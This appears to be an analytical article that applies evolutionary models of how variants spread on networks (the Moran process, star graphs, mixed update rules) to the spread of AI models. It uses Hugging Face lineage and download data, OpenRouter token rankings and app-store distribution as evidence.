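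For r = 1.1 this gives 12.4%, compared with 9.1% in a large well-mixed population. The benefit ends at r = 1.618. At r = 3, the Fan gives 48% and the well-mixed population 67%, because the loss of half of all newcomers at the start now outweighs the gain from later competition.

The Fan suppresses selection when copying comes first, and the star does so when removal comes first. Svoboda and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why networks that amplify selection under both rules are so hard to find. In any given network and for any starting slot, a newcomer's chance of spreading to a second slot before going extinct can exceed the well-mixed level under one of the rules, but never under both.

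They nevertheless built a network that amplifies selection under both rules, by joining an 801-slot Fan to a 200-slot birth-death amplifier through a single, rarely used link. At r = 1.05, it raises the fixation probability by 44% under birth-death updating and by 14% under death-birth updating. Copies cross the link mainly from the part that amplifies selection under the rule in use, which is the birth-death amplifier under birth-death updating and the Fan under death-birth updating. Large enough networks of this kind amplify selection under both rules for every r between 1 and 1.2.

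These constructions need links that carry copies at extremely unequal rates. They prove that amplification is possible when removal comes first, but they give little reason to expect it in a market that nobody designed to produce it. The smallest known example without such unequal rates has eleven slots and raises the odds by less than one part in ten million.

### The intrinsic death rate

Both orders can occur in the same market, as when one app adopts a rival's model while another loses its own to a retirement. Dew and Overton combine them in a continuous-time model. Each variant makes copies at a rate equal to its fitness, so an incumbent, with fitness 1, makes one copy per unit of time on average. Each copy replaces a neighbour, as in a birth-death step. Every slot also falls empty at a rate d, the *intrinsic death rate*, which doesn't depend on copying or on which variant holds the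 slot. The neighbours then compete to fill it, as in a death-birth step. At d = 0 the model reduces to birth-death updating, and as d grows it approaches death-birth updating.

*Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of events in which removal comes first as d/(φ + d), where φ is the average fitness in the population. With d = 0.5 and hardly any newcomers yet, φ is close to 1, so removal comes first in about one event in three.

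For a variant with r above 1 and a very large number of slots, Dew and Overton found that

star − well mixed = −4d(r − 1) / (r(r + 4d)).

The well-mixed probability is 1 − 1/r, so the star's is (r − 1)/(r + 4d). With r = 3 and d = 0.5, the variant takes over a well-mixed population with probability 0.67 and the star with probability 0.40, a difference of −4/15, or −0.27. Without any retirements, the same variant would take over a large star with probability 0.89.

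A variant's chance on the star is thus r/(r + 4d) times its well-mixed chance, and variants with small advantages lose the largest share of it. For r = 1.1, the chance is half the well-mixed value at d = 0.275, when slots empty about a quarter as often as incumbents make copies.

The formula is valid only when d is well above 1/√N. At d = 0, it wrongly makes the star equal to the well-mixed population, although a star without retirements amplifies selection. The formula therefore can't show where the star switches from amplifying selection to suppressing it, but Dew and Overton proved that this happens at a death rate no higher than 1/√N. That limit is 0.1 for 100 slots and 0.01 for 10,000.

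Suppose an incumbent makes one copy a month from each slot it holds. A star of 100 slots then suppresses selection if the average slot empties more than once every ten months for reasons unrelated to a newcomer. For a star of 10,000 slots, once every eight years or slightly longer is enough. Because d measures removal relative to copying, slower copying lowers the retirement rate needed for suppression. With one copy a year instead of one a month, the larger star suppresses selection even if the average slot empties only once a century.

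The square root comes from two opposing effects. Fitness counts twice on a star only if the centre's outward copies depend on how fast the centre's model copies itself. The centre makes about one such copy per unit of time. In the same time, about Nd outer slots fall empty and take the centre's model regardless of its fitness, so the benefit of counting fitness twice falls as 1/(Nd). Retirements also increase the role of luck, because a newcomer's brief stay in the centre may coincide with several openings or with none. This drawback grows in proportion to d. The benefit and the drawback balance when d is of order 1/√N.

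Dew and Overton's star has self-loops, so a copy can land on its own parent, and their simulations cover only 4 to 50 slots. The reversal doesn't depend on the self-loops. On a star of 100 slots without them, the transition probabilities of the mixed process give a crossing for r = 1.1 at a death rate of about 0.09, close to the bound. But the drop is smaller without self-loops. On a very large star, the fixation probability is then (r − 1)/(r + d), which gives 0.57 instead of 0.40 for r = 3 and d = 0.5. The direction of the effect and its dependence on N are therefore more reliable than the exact size of the loss.

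The bound applies only to advantageous variants. Under pure death-birth updating, a star clearly helps variants that copy more slowly than the incumbent, but the bound doesn't show at what death rate it begins to do so. Tkadlec and colleagues' limits apply more widely, because they found similar ones for every mixture with a fixed share of death-birth steps, however small. In such a mixture, any amplification again disappears once r is large enough.

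### Mixing the rules is not averaging them

Brewster and colleagues proved that a neutral variant's chance of taking over, averaged over all starting slots, is 1/N on any N-slot network with two-way links, whatever the mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating. The starting slot can still matter a great deal. A neutral variant that starts in the centre of a 100-slot star has a 0.01% chance of taking over under birth-death updating and a 50% chance under death-birth updating. If the two kinds of step are equally common, its chance is exactly 1%, the same as from any other slot.

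A mixture can also produce a result outside the range of the two pure rules. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five slots. A neutral variant that starts in one particular slot has a 19.4% chance of taking over all five under birth-death updating and 16.7% under death-birth, but 20% under an equal mixture. Predicting the outcome in a market with both kinds of event therefore requires a calculation for the actual mixture rather than interpolation between the pure rules.

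All these results, including Dew and Overton's, assume one individual per slot. But a node that represents a company with hundreds of apps, or a region with thousands of users, holds a group. Yagoobi and colleagues count sixteen rules for such networks with copying first and sixteen with removal first, depending on whether fitness affects the choice of group, the choice of individual within it, or both. Researchers have studied only a few of these rules in detail. Under one that corresponds to death-birth updating, a star of groups either amplifies selection within a limited range of r or lowers every variant's chances, depending on the sizes of the outer groups relative to the central one. The 1/√N bound has no established counterpart for networks of groups.

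## What download and lineage records show about model hubs

Hugging Face, the source of nearly all the public data, records which model a file was made from and how often people download it. Lineage records are evidence of inheritance and download counts are rough evidence of differential copying, but neither covers removal, and model hubs keep no list of which model replaced which in each app.

### Wide, shallow family trees

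Anyone who uploads a fine-tune to Hugging Face can name its parent in a metadata tag. Other tags mark quantizations, merges of several models, and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Laufer and colleagues collected the tags of every public model and linked children to parents to form family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models in five generations.

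The comparisons of relatives include only fine-tunes, because quantizations and adapters rarely have offspring and a merge has more than one parent. In this set, 191,072 models have a recorded parent, but only 40,922 have a recorded grandparent and 10,965 a great-grandparent. About 79% of these fine-tunes therefore come directly from a model with no recorded parent. Some chains reach nearly 40 generations, but many trees consist mostly of one model and its direct fine-tunes.

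The counts include about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes that share a parent model, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. Two fine-tunes picked at random have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing a parent, as they would if all the fine-tunes were split evenly among 150 parent models.

The true trees are probably somewhat deeper than the recorded ones. If an uploader leaves out the tag, one lineage appears as two, and a model family released in several sizes appears as several unrelated roots.

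One-way distribution would produce wide, shallow family trees, but other networks could too. A family tree never contains a loop, even in a well-mixed population, because every child is younger than its parent. In a star, unlike a one-way network, copies get back to the centre. On a hub, this would happen if a developer such as Alibaba built its next release on an outsider's fine-tune of its own model. The published counts don't separate such cases from the rest.

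Copies pass between large developers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), which covers activity from January to August. According to the summary, most American releases above 100 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) build on Chinese models. The upstream end therefore looks more like a small group whose members sometimes copy from one another than a single source. In theory, selection still works in such a group, but weakly.

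### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. They turned each model's metadata (licence, task, languages, software library and so on) into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and compared the lists. Related models were much more similar than random pairs, but siblings were more similar to each other than parent and child were.

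Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a child would be one round of changes away from its parent and two rounds away from its sibling. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, a base model might list twelve languages and a restrictive licence. If two strangers fine-tune it with the same popular tool, and both list only English and choose an open licence, their models will share a language list and licence that differ from the parent's.

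The pattern held for all three similarity measures, on both metadata and model cards. However, none of these comparisons used the models' weights or behavior. Software that writes the same tags into every fine-tune would make siblings look alike even if they behaved quite differently.

This matters for any claim that selection has spread a trait. In the Moran process, a copy is identical to its parent, so a trait can become common only through selection or chance. On a model hub, a trait can also become common because nearly everyone who makes a copy adds it. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing parents with their own offspring, using family trees rather than download rankings.

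### Licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues found that several traits changed mostly in one direction. They call this drift, unlike biologists, whose term "neutral drift" refers to change with no preferred direction.

Licences differ between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 recorded cases. Among the twenty most common licences, a single ranking from upstream to downstream fits 132 of the 140 one-way changes. If the directions were random, the best ranking would fit little more than half. The upstream end is mainly restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, while the downstream end is permissive licences and copyleft ones, which require derivatives to stay open. The Gemma licence obliges anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms, yet its most frequent replacements are Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain no such terms. Laufer and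 colleagues conclude that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, but carelessness when filling in an upload form would produce the same pattern.

Child models list fewer languages than their parents, and the change is overwhelmingly towards English. Their model cards are also about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Tasks change in 23% of cases, mostly from basic ones, such as filling in a missing word, to more specialized ones, such as classification.

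Download records show a different trend for licences. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with open-use licences receive a declining share of downloads, while licences that require attribution are gaining share. Models that make users accept conditions before downloading are also gaining, though they still account for only 3.6% of downloads. Both findings can hold because developers can release new base models on stricter terms while the people who adapt them drop those terms. A trait can therefore become less common within lineages while becoming more common across the market.

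Download and lineage records both show a decline in transparency. Models with disclosed and available training data received 79% of downloads up to 2022 but just under 40% in 2025, while model cards became less detailed within lineages.

### Which downloads count

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

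Automated traffic remained a problem. For example, the testing system of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly downloads the small model OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues base many of their results on a rolling window, which counts a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. This filter removes much of the noise, but it also makes every model appear to fall out of use after a year, even if an app has run on it for three.

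Researchers must also choose whom to credit for a download. When someone downloads a compressed copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the download can count for whoever made the copy or for Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues use both methods, and their charts of market share over time credit the original developer.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and the embedding models that turn text into numbers for search engines. A download here is any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a script. Lambert and Brand removed days with abnormal spikes from the historical data.

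### Concentration fell until 2024 and rose in 2025

Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. Four equal competitors would produce an HHI of 0.25, and a monopoly has an HHI of 1. They also use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all participants, from 0 when all have the same share to 1 when one has everything.

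In 2021, the HHI was around 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (The paper reverses these two figures, which can't be right, because each developer's downloads count towards one country, so countries are at least as concentrated as developers.) Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%.

Concentration fell after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of hobbyists began to publish adapters for particular artistic styles, and the share of developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than 50%. Concentration kept falling into 2024, then rose again in 2025 for models, developers and countries. Longpre and colleagues attribute the rise to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which together received 14% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025.

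A rough estimate from the leaderboard for those recent models puts the HHI for single models below 0.01, since the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, has only 2.8% of downloads. The HHI for developers is about 0.05, the same as for twenty developers with equal shares. About half of that comes from one account, lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' base models and trains none of its own.

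The leaderboard gives an index of about 0.23 for countries, but Longpre and colleagues count unaffiliated users as one country and online organizations as another. Those two categories account for three quarters of the index, although they contain many largely unconnected people.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient can give opposite impressions of the same hub when most of its files go unused but many others compete for downloads. In the August 2026 data, according to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977, close to the maximum. But 1.5% of 2.96 million repositories is about 44,000, and if they all had equal shares, the HHI would be 0.00002.

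Hugging Face's spring report appears to overstate how concentrated downloads are. It says that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a larger group, the 2,875 models (about 0.15% of the hub) that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. Both statements can hardly be true of the same data. The 200 most downloaded models of all time would almost certainly be among the 2,875, which would leave the other 2,675 with practically no downloads, although each made the top 200 in some week. The spring report's four authors all worked on the earlier paper, so most likely the 49.6% belongs to the 2,875 models and was misreported in the retelling.

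The figures for rarely used models don't match either. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in August 2026, so about 430,000 had 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 such models a year earlier. Comparing the two analyses is unsafe. Lifetime downloads can't go down, so the analyses must count them differently unless developers deleted hundreds of thousands of models.

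### Repackagers as a middle layer

lmstudio-community belongs to a group of accounts that convert models rather than train them. Developers usually release weights in a form suited to data centres. A repackager quantizes them and saves them in a format such as GGUF, which ordinary computers can run with the program llama.cpp. Three such accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of the downloads of recent models in the data of Longpre and colleagues.

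In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories marked as GGUF rose by 464%, according to The AI Wire, while the number marked for transformers, the standard library for researchers, rose by 16%. Alibaba's own team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Constellation Research, quoting the August report, says that a repackager called Unsloth is now the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google. Other people build on Unsloth's converted copies as they would on an original.

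For many users, then, a model goes from a developer to a repackager to their own machine. This path only weakly resembles the theory's layered funnel, in which each layer is narrower than the last and variants compete for scarce places. The layers here widen, from a few developers to more repackagers to a great many users. Repackagers can also store as many models as they like, so converting one release doesn't push out another.

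Repackagers still have some influence over which models spread. Most people with an ordinary computer can't run a model that nobody has converted, and a poor conversion can make a good model look bad. Longpre and colleagues compare the repackagers' role to that of cloud providers in traditional computing.

### Old files and new families

The AI Wire reports that of the 25 most downloaded models in August 2026, thirteen date from 2022 and none from 2026. Some of the thirteen may be older, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and assigned that month to everything already on the hub. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about 70% of what Longpre and colleagues found for the whole hub over five years using a stricter counting method.

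Only one model is in the top 25 for both likes and downloads. According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average. A program that fetches the same small model every time it restarts generates downloads without anybody making a choice. Download totals therefore don't show whether these old models are well-entrenched incumbents in their slots or are running in test systems that serve no users.

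Models under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion have 1%. Small search models and giant chatbots rarely compete for the same uses, so a concentration index for the whole hub combines many separate markets. Concentration can be far higher within a single size class. Among the ten most downloaded language models of 100 to 250 billion parameters in Lambert and Brand's list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 48% of downloads. The HHI for those ten is 0.26, compared with less than 0.01 for individual models across the hub.

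Derivatives show the rise of new families more clearly. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen models were the base for 1% of the fine-tunes and adaptations that appeared in January 2024 and 69% of those that appeared in February 2026. They count a derivative only if its uploader tagged the parent model and it has more than five downloads, and they leave out repackaged copies.

Totals for Qwen vary widely. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in its spring report, or over 200,000 if every model that mentions Qwen in its tags is included. The August count was 151,448, which is 2.6 times Meta's, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months, according to a statement reported by Fortune (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* found the download claim about a third higher than Hugging Face's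 record. Qwen leads by every count, but measuring its growth between two dates requires using the same definition for both.

Lambert and Brand also propose a measure that comes closer to relative fitness than raw totals do. Their relative adoption metric divides a model's downloads since release by those of the tenth-ranked model of the same size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t),

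where D is the number of downloads of model m after t days and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure in its size class b. It removes the advantage that small models have from being cheap to run, and the advantage that old models have from being old. It isn't r, because the comparison is with a fixed yardstick and not with the incumbent in some slot.

The results suggest that a model's early success is a poor predictor of its later success. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 times the yardstick after a week to 0.8 times after three months, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6. The Moran process gives each variant a single r for its whole life, so for models like these, an r estimated in the first week would have been badly wrong.

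### What downloads miss

A model's download count doesn't reliably measure how much it is used. A cloud company may download a model once and serve millions of people from that copy. Counts can also be too high, because a test script may download the same model a thousand times without anyone using it. Lambert and Brand note both problems, and add that some users get their models from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Models available only through an API don't appear in download counts at all, and even an open model can be popular on routers while few people download it.

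Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that downloads correlate strongly with their other usage data. This supports using downloads to see which model families are rising. It gives weaker support for using them to measure how many slots a model holds, because broad trends can correlate even when there are large errors in individual cases.

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software, now choose and fetch models from the hub too, and the August report includes data on them. According to The AI Wire, Anthropic's Claude Code produced 67.8% of coding-agent traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. A large shift in downloads may therefore reflect which agent was most active that month.

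Longpre and colleagues' logs cover only models that were still public at the time of collection. This is the most serious gap for studying replacement, because the logs omit the whole history of any model its developer had deleted by then, including the moment when its users had to find something else.

### Why a high HHI doesn't show who replaces whom

The HHI describes how shares are distributed at one time. It stays the same if the leader and the runner-up swap places. Lambert and Brand's data on new derivatives show how much it can hide:

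| Month | Most used base for new derivatives | Share | HHI is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 0.32 |
| August 2024 | Meta | 44% | 0.19 |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | 0.48 |

The lead changed hands twice in little more than two years, and by the end, European models, including Mistral's, accounted for 4% of new derivatives. The index alone doesn't show these changes, only that a fairly concentrated market became more concentrated.

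Even a change of leader doesn't prove replacement. American models had 177 million of the 339 million cumulative downloads that Lambert and Brand had tracked by March 2025, or 52%. A year later they had 723 million of 2.04 billion, or 35%. Their share fell by a third even though their downloads quadrupled. Many apps may have switched to Chinese models, or most of the new downloads may have come from apps that had never used an American one. Only switching would count as replacement in the Moran process.

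The index is also blind to the shape of the network. Take 100 apps, 60 of which run one model and 40 an equally fit rival. The HHI is 0.52 in each of the following cases, but the prospects of a newcomer with r = 1.1 in a random slot are quite different:

- If each model has its own source and the sources never copy from anyone, the newcomer can't take over.
- If every app can copy every other, it takes over 9.1% of the time.
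- If the apps form a star and copying comes before removal, it takes over 17.0% of the time.

Knowing that Hugging Face hosts most open models doesn't help either, because it stores rival models side by side, and a new model doesn't have to displace another to be hosted there.

The weekly top-200 lists come closer to showing turnover. Over 265 weeks, 2,875 models filled the lists' 53,000 places, so each model spent an average of about 18 weeks there in total. On average, about ten models a week, or 5% of the list, appeared for the first time. But a model can drop off the list because other models grew faster, even if every app that used it still does.

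## What usage records show about API routers and app stores

A download shows that somebody fetched a model once. A router's log shows which model answered each request and when, so it comes closer to recording which models hold the slots. But routers report traffic in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and one heavily used app can account for more tokens than a thousand lightly used ones.

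### Who picks the model and who picks the host

An app's programmer decides how much to leave to the router. At one extreme, the programmer specifies the model in a request to OpenRouter, lists the companies that may host it and turns off all alternatives. The router then just passes the request on, and the request fails if the listed hosts fail.

By default, the request names only the model and OpenRouter picks the host. Under an earlier rule, which OpenRouter's routing guide calls inverse-square weighting, a host charging $1 got four times as many requests as one charging $2. OpenRouter now estimates what a good response would cost at each host. It measures the price customers actually pay, the output speed and the wait before the first word. It also tracks how often a host rejects requests or fails, and whether its calls to outside tools are well formed. Hosts close to the best share most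 of the traffic, and a weighted random draw picks the host for each request. Those far behind still get a few requests so that OpenRouter notices if they improve.

A host's chance of getting the next new conversation depends on its current price and performance, and hardly on how many conversations it got yesterday. So hosts here compete, but unlike variants in the Moran process, they don't take over or die out by chance. Under the old rule, a host 10% cheaper than its only rival would have settled at 55% of requests.

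This competition can still affect which variants people use, because hosts may run differently compressed copies of the same open model. Only one of OpenRouter's measurements, the check on tool calls, concerns answer quality. A cheap, fast, heavily compressed copy could therefore gain traffic even if its answers are somewhat worse, unless customers use the setting that limits how much a host may compress the model.

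Customers who request the Auto Router instead of a model leave both choices to OpenRouter. They can still set a cost tier and list the models they allow or exclude. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Router*, the router ignores some older models unless a customer's list includes them, and it evaluates new ones as they come out. An app can therefore start using a model the app's developer has never heard of.

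An earlier Auto Router used software from another company, NotDiamond, to choose models. The current one costs more per task by default because it can pick from a wider range of models. A decision at OpenRouter can therefore change what runs in every app that kept the default, much as in one-way distribution. The apps don't all get the same model, though, because their tasks differ.

The software company LiteLLM moves this decision closer to the app. In LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*, the customer sorts models into tiers, such as a cheap model for simple questions and a stronger one for hard tasks, and the router picks only among those. A new model gets no traffic until someone at the customer adds it to a tier.

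### A study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Most of its results cover the 13 months to November 2025. It describes each request as running on a model the user had selected, so the figures mainly reflect the choices of app makers and users, not the router's.

The study's records give the time, model, host, number of tokens and a few technical details for each request, but not its text. Information about what people used the models for comes from a Google classifier that labels about 0.25% of requests, from customers who agreed to this in return for lower prices. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a long prompt, those may well be the app's standing instructions, so some labels probably describe the app better than the user's question.

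Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenRouter, and the other two work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The paper advises developers to integrate several models and choose the best for each job, which is the service OpenRouter sells. These interests are a reason to treat the paper's interpretations with some care, though they don't make its counts wrong.

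Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures for their own study and rejected them. They judged its range of models and its user base to be limited, and its numbers skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. A customer who wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, while someone who wants a little-known open model may find it most easily through a router. (Longpre's group has a stake in the question too. Four of its nine members work for Hugging Face, whose downloads they preferred as a measure.)

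OpenRouter was also fairly small at the time. *State of AI*, the investor a16z's own summary of the study, puts OpenRouter's traffic at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with an average of 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API in October 2025.

### From two models to many, and back to one

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models accounted for much of the growth. Their share of tokens was as low as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open and closed models had reached an equilibrium, with open models at roughly 30%.

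In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter's data attributed to named models in one week of mid-2026.

The lead among open-weight models changed just as quickly. At first, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens. (The paper dates this to late 2024, but R1 came out only in January 2025.) By late 2025, no model had more than about 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the traffic.

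Lambert and Brand used a different extract from OpenRouter, the ten most used open models of each month. In their data, V3 and R1 peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026. Meta's models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although zero only means that none of them made the top ten. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% a month later.

The popularity of model families differs between routers and hubs. Qwen leads on Hugging Face, but on OpenRouter DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens during the study period and Qwen 5.6 trillion. Derivatives also matter much less on OpenRouter. Of the ten open-weight developers with the most traffic there, only TNGTech mainly adapts other companies' models, and it had about 3% of the ten developers' tokens. Small models dominate downloads but were losing share on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues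 point out that people often run small models on their own machines, where routers can't count them.

They also described a decisive shift towards fragmentation among open models. For some time, the rankings were consistent with this. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data up to September 6, 2026, the top four models came from four developers (Tencent, OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek) and were within 2.3 trillion tokens of one another.

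DeepSeek then moved well ahead of its competitors. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported 41 trillion tokens for its V4.1 Flash in the second week of October. A revised version, V4.1-Flash-1017, ranked first by October 25, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The table continues with figures for November 22 from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and for November 29 from Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*.

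| Week ending | All tokens (trillions) | Leading model | Its tokens (trillions) | Its share | HHI is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2026 | 172 | V4.1 Flash | 41 | 24% | 0.06 |
| November 22, 2026 | 210 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 65 | 31% | 0.10 |
| November 29, 2026 | 252 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 100 | 40% | 0.16 |

In the last of these weeks, the leading model processed more tokens than the rest of the top ten combined. The market's fragmentation in late 2025 was evidently temporary.

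### How much of this is replacement

The clearest case of replacement in these rankings happened within a single lineage. While DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 rose to 65 trillion tokens a week, its predecessor fell from 41 trillion to 15.4 trillion. App makers may have compared the two and switched. Or their apps may have requested the newest version of the family, in which case the release moved them automatically, regardless of the new version's relative fitness. The traffic that stayed with the old version suggests that at least some apps name an exact version. Weekly totals don't show how much of the traffic that moved did so for each reason.

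Growth in total traffic accounts for much of the change between model families. OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of late November 2025 and 252 trillion in a week a year later. The three American models in the latest top ten had only about 7% of the traffic, but their 18.3 trillion tokens were more than twice what the entire platform had handled a year before. Chinese models came to dominate mainly by filling new demand, so a process with a fixed number of slots describes the change poorly.

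Estimates of relative fitness from these figures also vary widely from week to week. In the week to November 22, V4.1-Flash-1017 grew by 16% while all other traffic grew by about 5%, which would suggest an r of roughly 1.10 per week. The following week it grew by 54% while other traffic again grew by about 5%, for an r of 1.47. The model was the same in both weeks, but a handful of large customers could produce a jump of that size.

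OpenRouter warns against reading too much into its token counts, which don't measure requests, users or spending and leave out requests that customers keep private. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 over the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, and coding prompts often exceed 20,000. If two models run in 100 apps each and one model's apps start sending four times as much text, that model's share of tokens rises from 50% to 80%, even though no app has changed its model.

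The ranking changes again when models are compared by spending. In *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, Liu (刘, 2026) reports OpenRouter's figures of November 23, in which coding made up 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of coding spending. V4.1-Flash-1017 led the whole platform in tokens but came sixth in coding spending, with 5.2%.

### Role-play and the effect of price

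About 52% of open-weight tokens went to role-play, and 15% to 20% to programming. The study's role-play category covers games, conversations with invented characters and everything the classifier labeled as adult content.

Closed models' share of role-play traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn, while the share of open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract these users because content filters restrict these models less. That is plausible, but records without any text can't confirm it. Role-play also uses many tokens at a low price, so cost could explain part of the shift.

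A single ranking therefore combines several separate competitions. In 2025, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. The two developers competed for the same slots much less than their overall rankings suggest.

Price seemed to matter little across models. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, about 13 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used Claude about 50% more. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents per million tokens but had roughly one eight-thousandth of Claude's usage.

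Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Expensive models were generally more capable, so differences in quality may have hidden the effect of price. A proper test would offer the same model at two prices. OpenRouter comes close to this when it chooses among hosts of the same model. Under its old inverse-square rule, a host that cut its price by 10% gained 23% more requests relative to its rivals, but that increase came from the router's formula rather than customers' judgment.

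More recent traffic suggests that price has become more important. Several of the leading models in November 2026 are from fast, cheap "Flash" lines, and Liu cites the brokerage UBS Securities as saying that customers who used to look only at capability now look for a better return on their spending.

### Who stays with a model

To see whether users stay, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions were mainly early groups, such as those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of these users were still active five months later.

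The paper calls this the Cinderella glass slipper effect. When a new model is the first that can handle some task, the users who had been waiting for it build their systems around it. Later users have less reason to stay, because by then rival models can do the task too. With GPT-4o mini, only the group that started in its launch month, July 2024, kept using it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting group. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

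Even the loyal groups lost users quickly. If users leave at a steady rate and 40% remain after five months, half have left in less than four months. The measure also overstates loyalty, because it counts anyone who returns, however briefly. A user who sends one request to Claude and a thousand to Gemini counts as active for both.

The explanation has other weaknesses. People who try a model in its first month may be more committed users of OpenRouter, whichever model they try. Some of those who disappear may have kept the model and started buying it directly from its developer, in which case no other model replaced it. Following the same users across several models would help separate loyalty to a model from loyalty to the router.

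The same paper also treats the rapid rise of new open models as a sign that switching is easy. Both findings can be true if a minority of apps depend heavily on one model while the rest switch often. But the Moran process assumes that each model has a single fitness value, r, which doesn't fit a model that keeps the users who came in May and loses those who came in August.

A model that is hard to give up is also replaced less often, but it doesn't necessarily spread faster. A star graph where copying comes before replacement doesn't amplify that kind of advantage.

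### App stores distribute apps, and app makers choose models

The charts and editors' picks in an app store can help an app find users, but they don't rank the models behind the apps, because each app's maker chooses its model. An app that doubles its users sends more traffic to its model but doesn't give it another slot. If the maker switches to another model, the new model fills the slot, but the store's download figures don't change.

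Concentration among apps can therefore be very different from concentration among models. Ten apps with equal shares of downloads have an HHI of 0.1, but if all ten use the same model, the HHI for models is 1. If a single app has the whole market and splits its requests equally among five models, the HHI is 1 for apps and 0.2 for models.

Some app makers do spread their requests like this. Replit sells an AI service that builds software for its customers. Replit's *Use Auto Mode* recommends letting the company pick a model for each task and choosing one by hand only when that control is necessary. When customers let Replit pick, its routing policy decides which models their requests reach.

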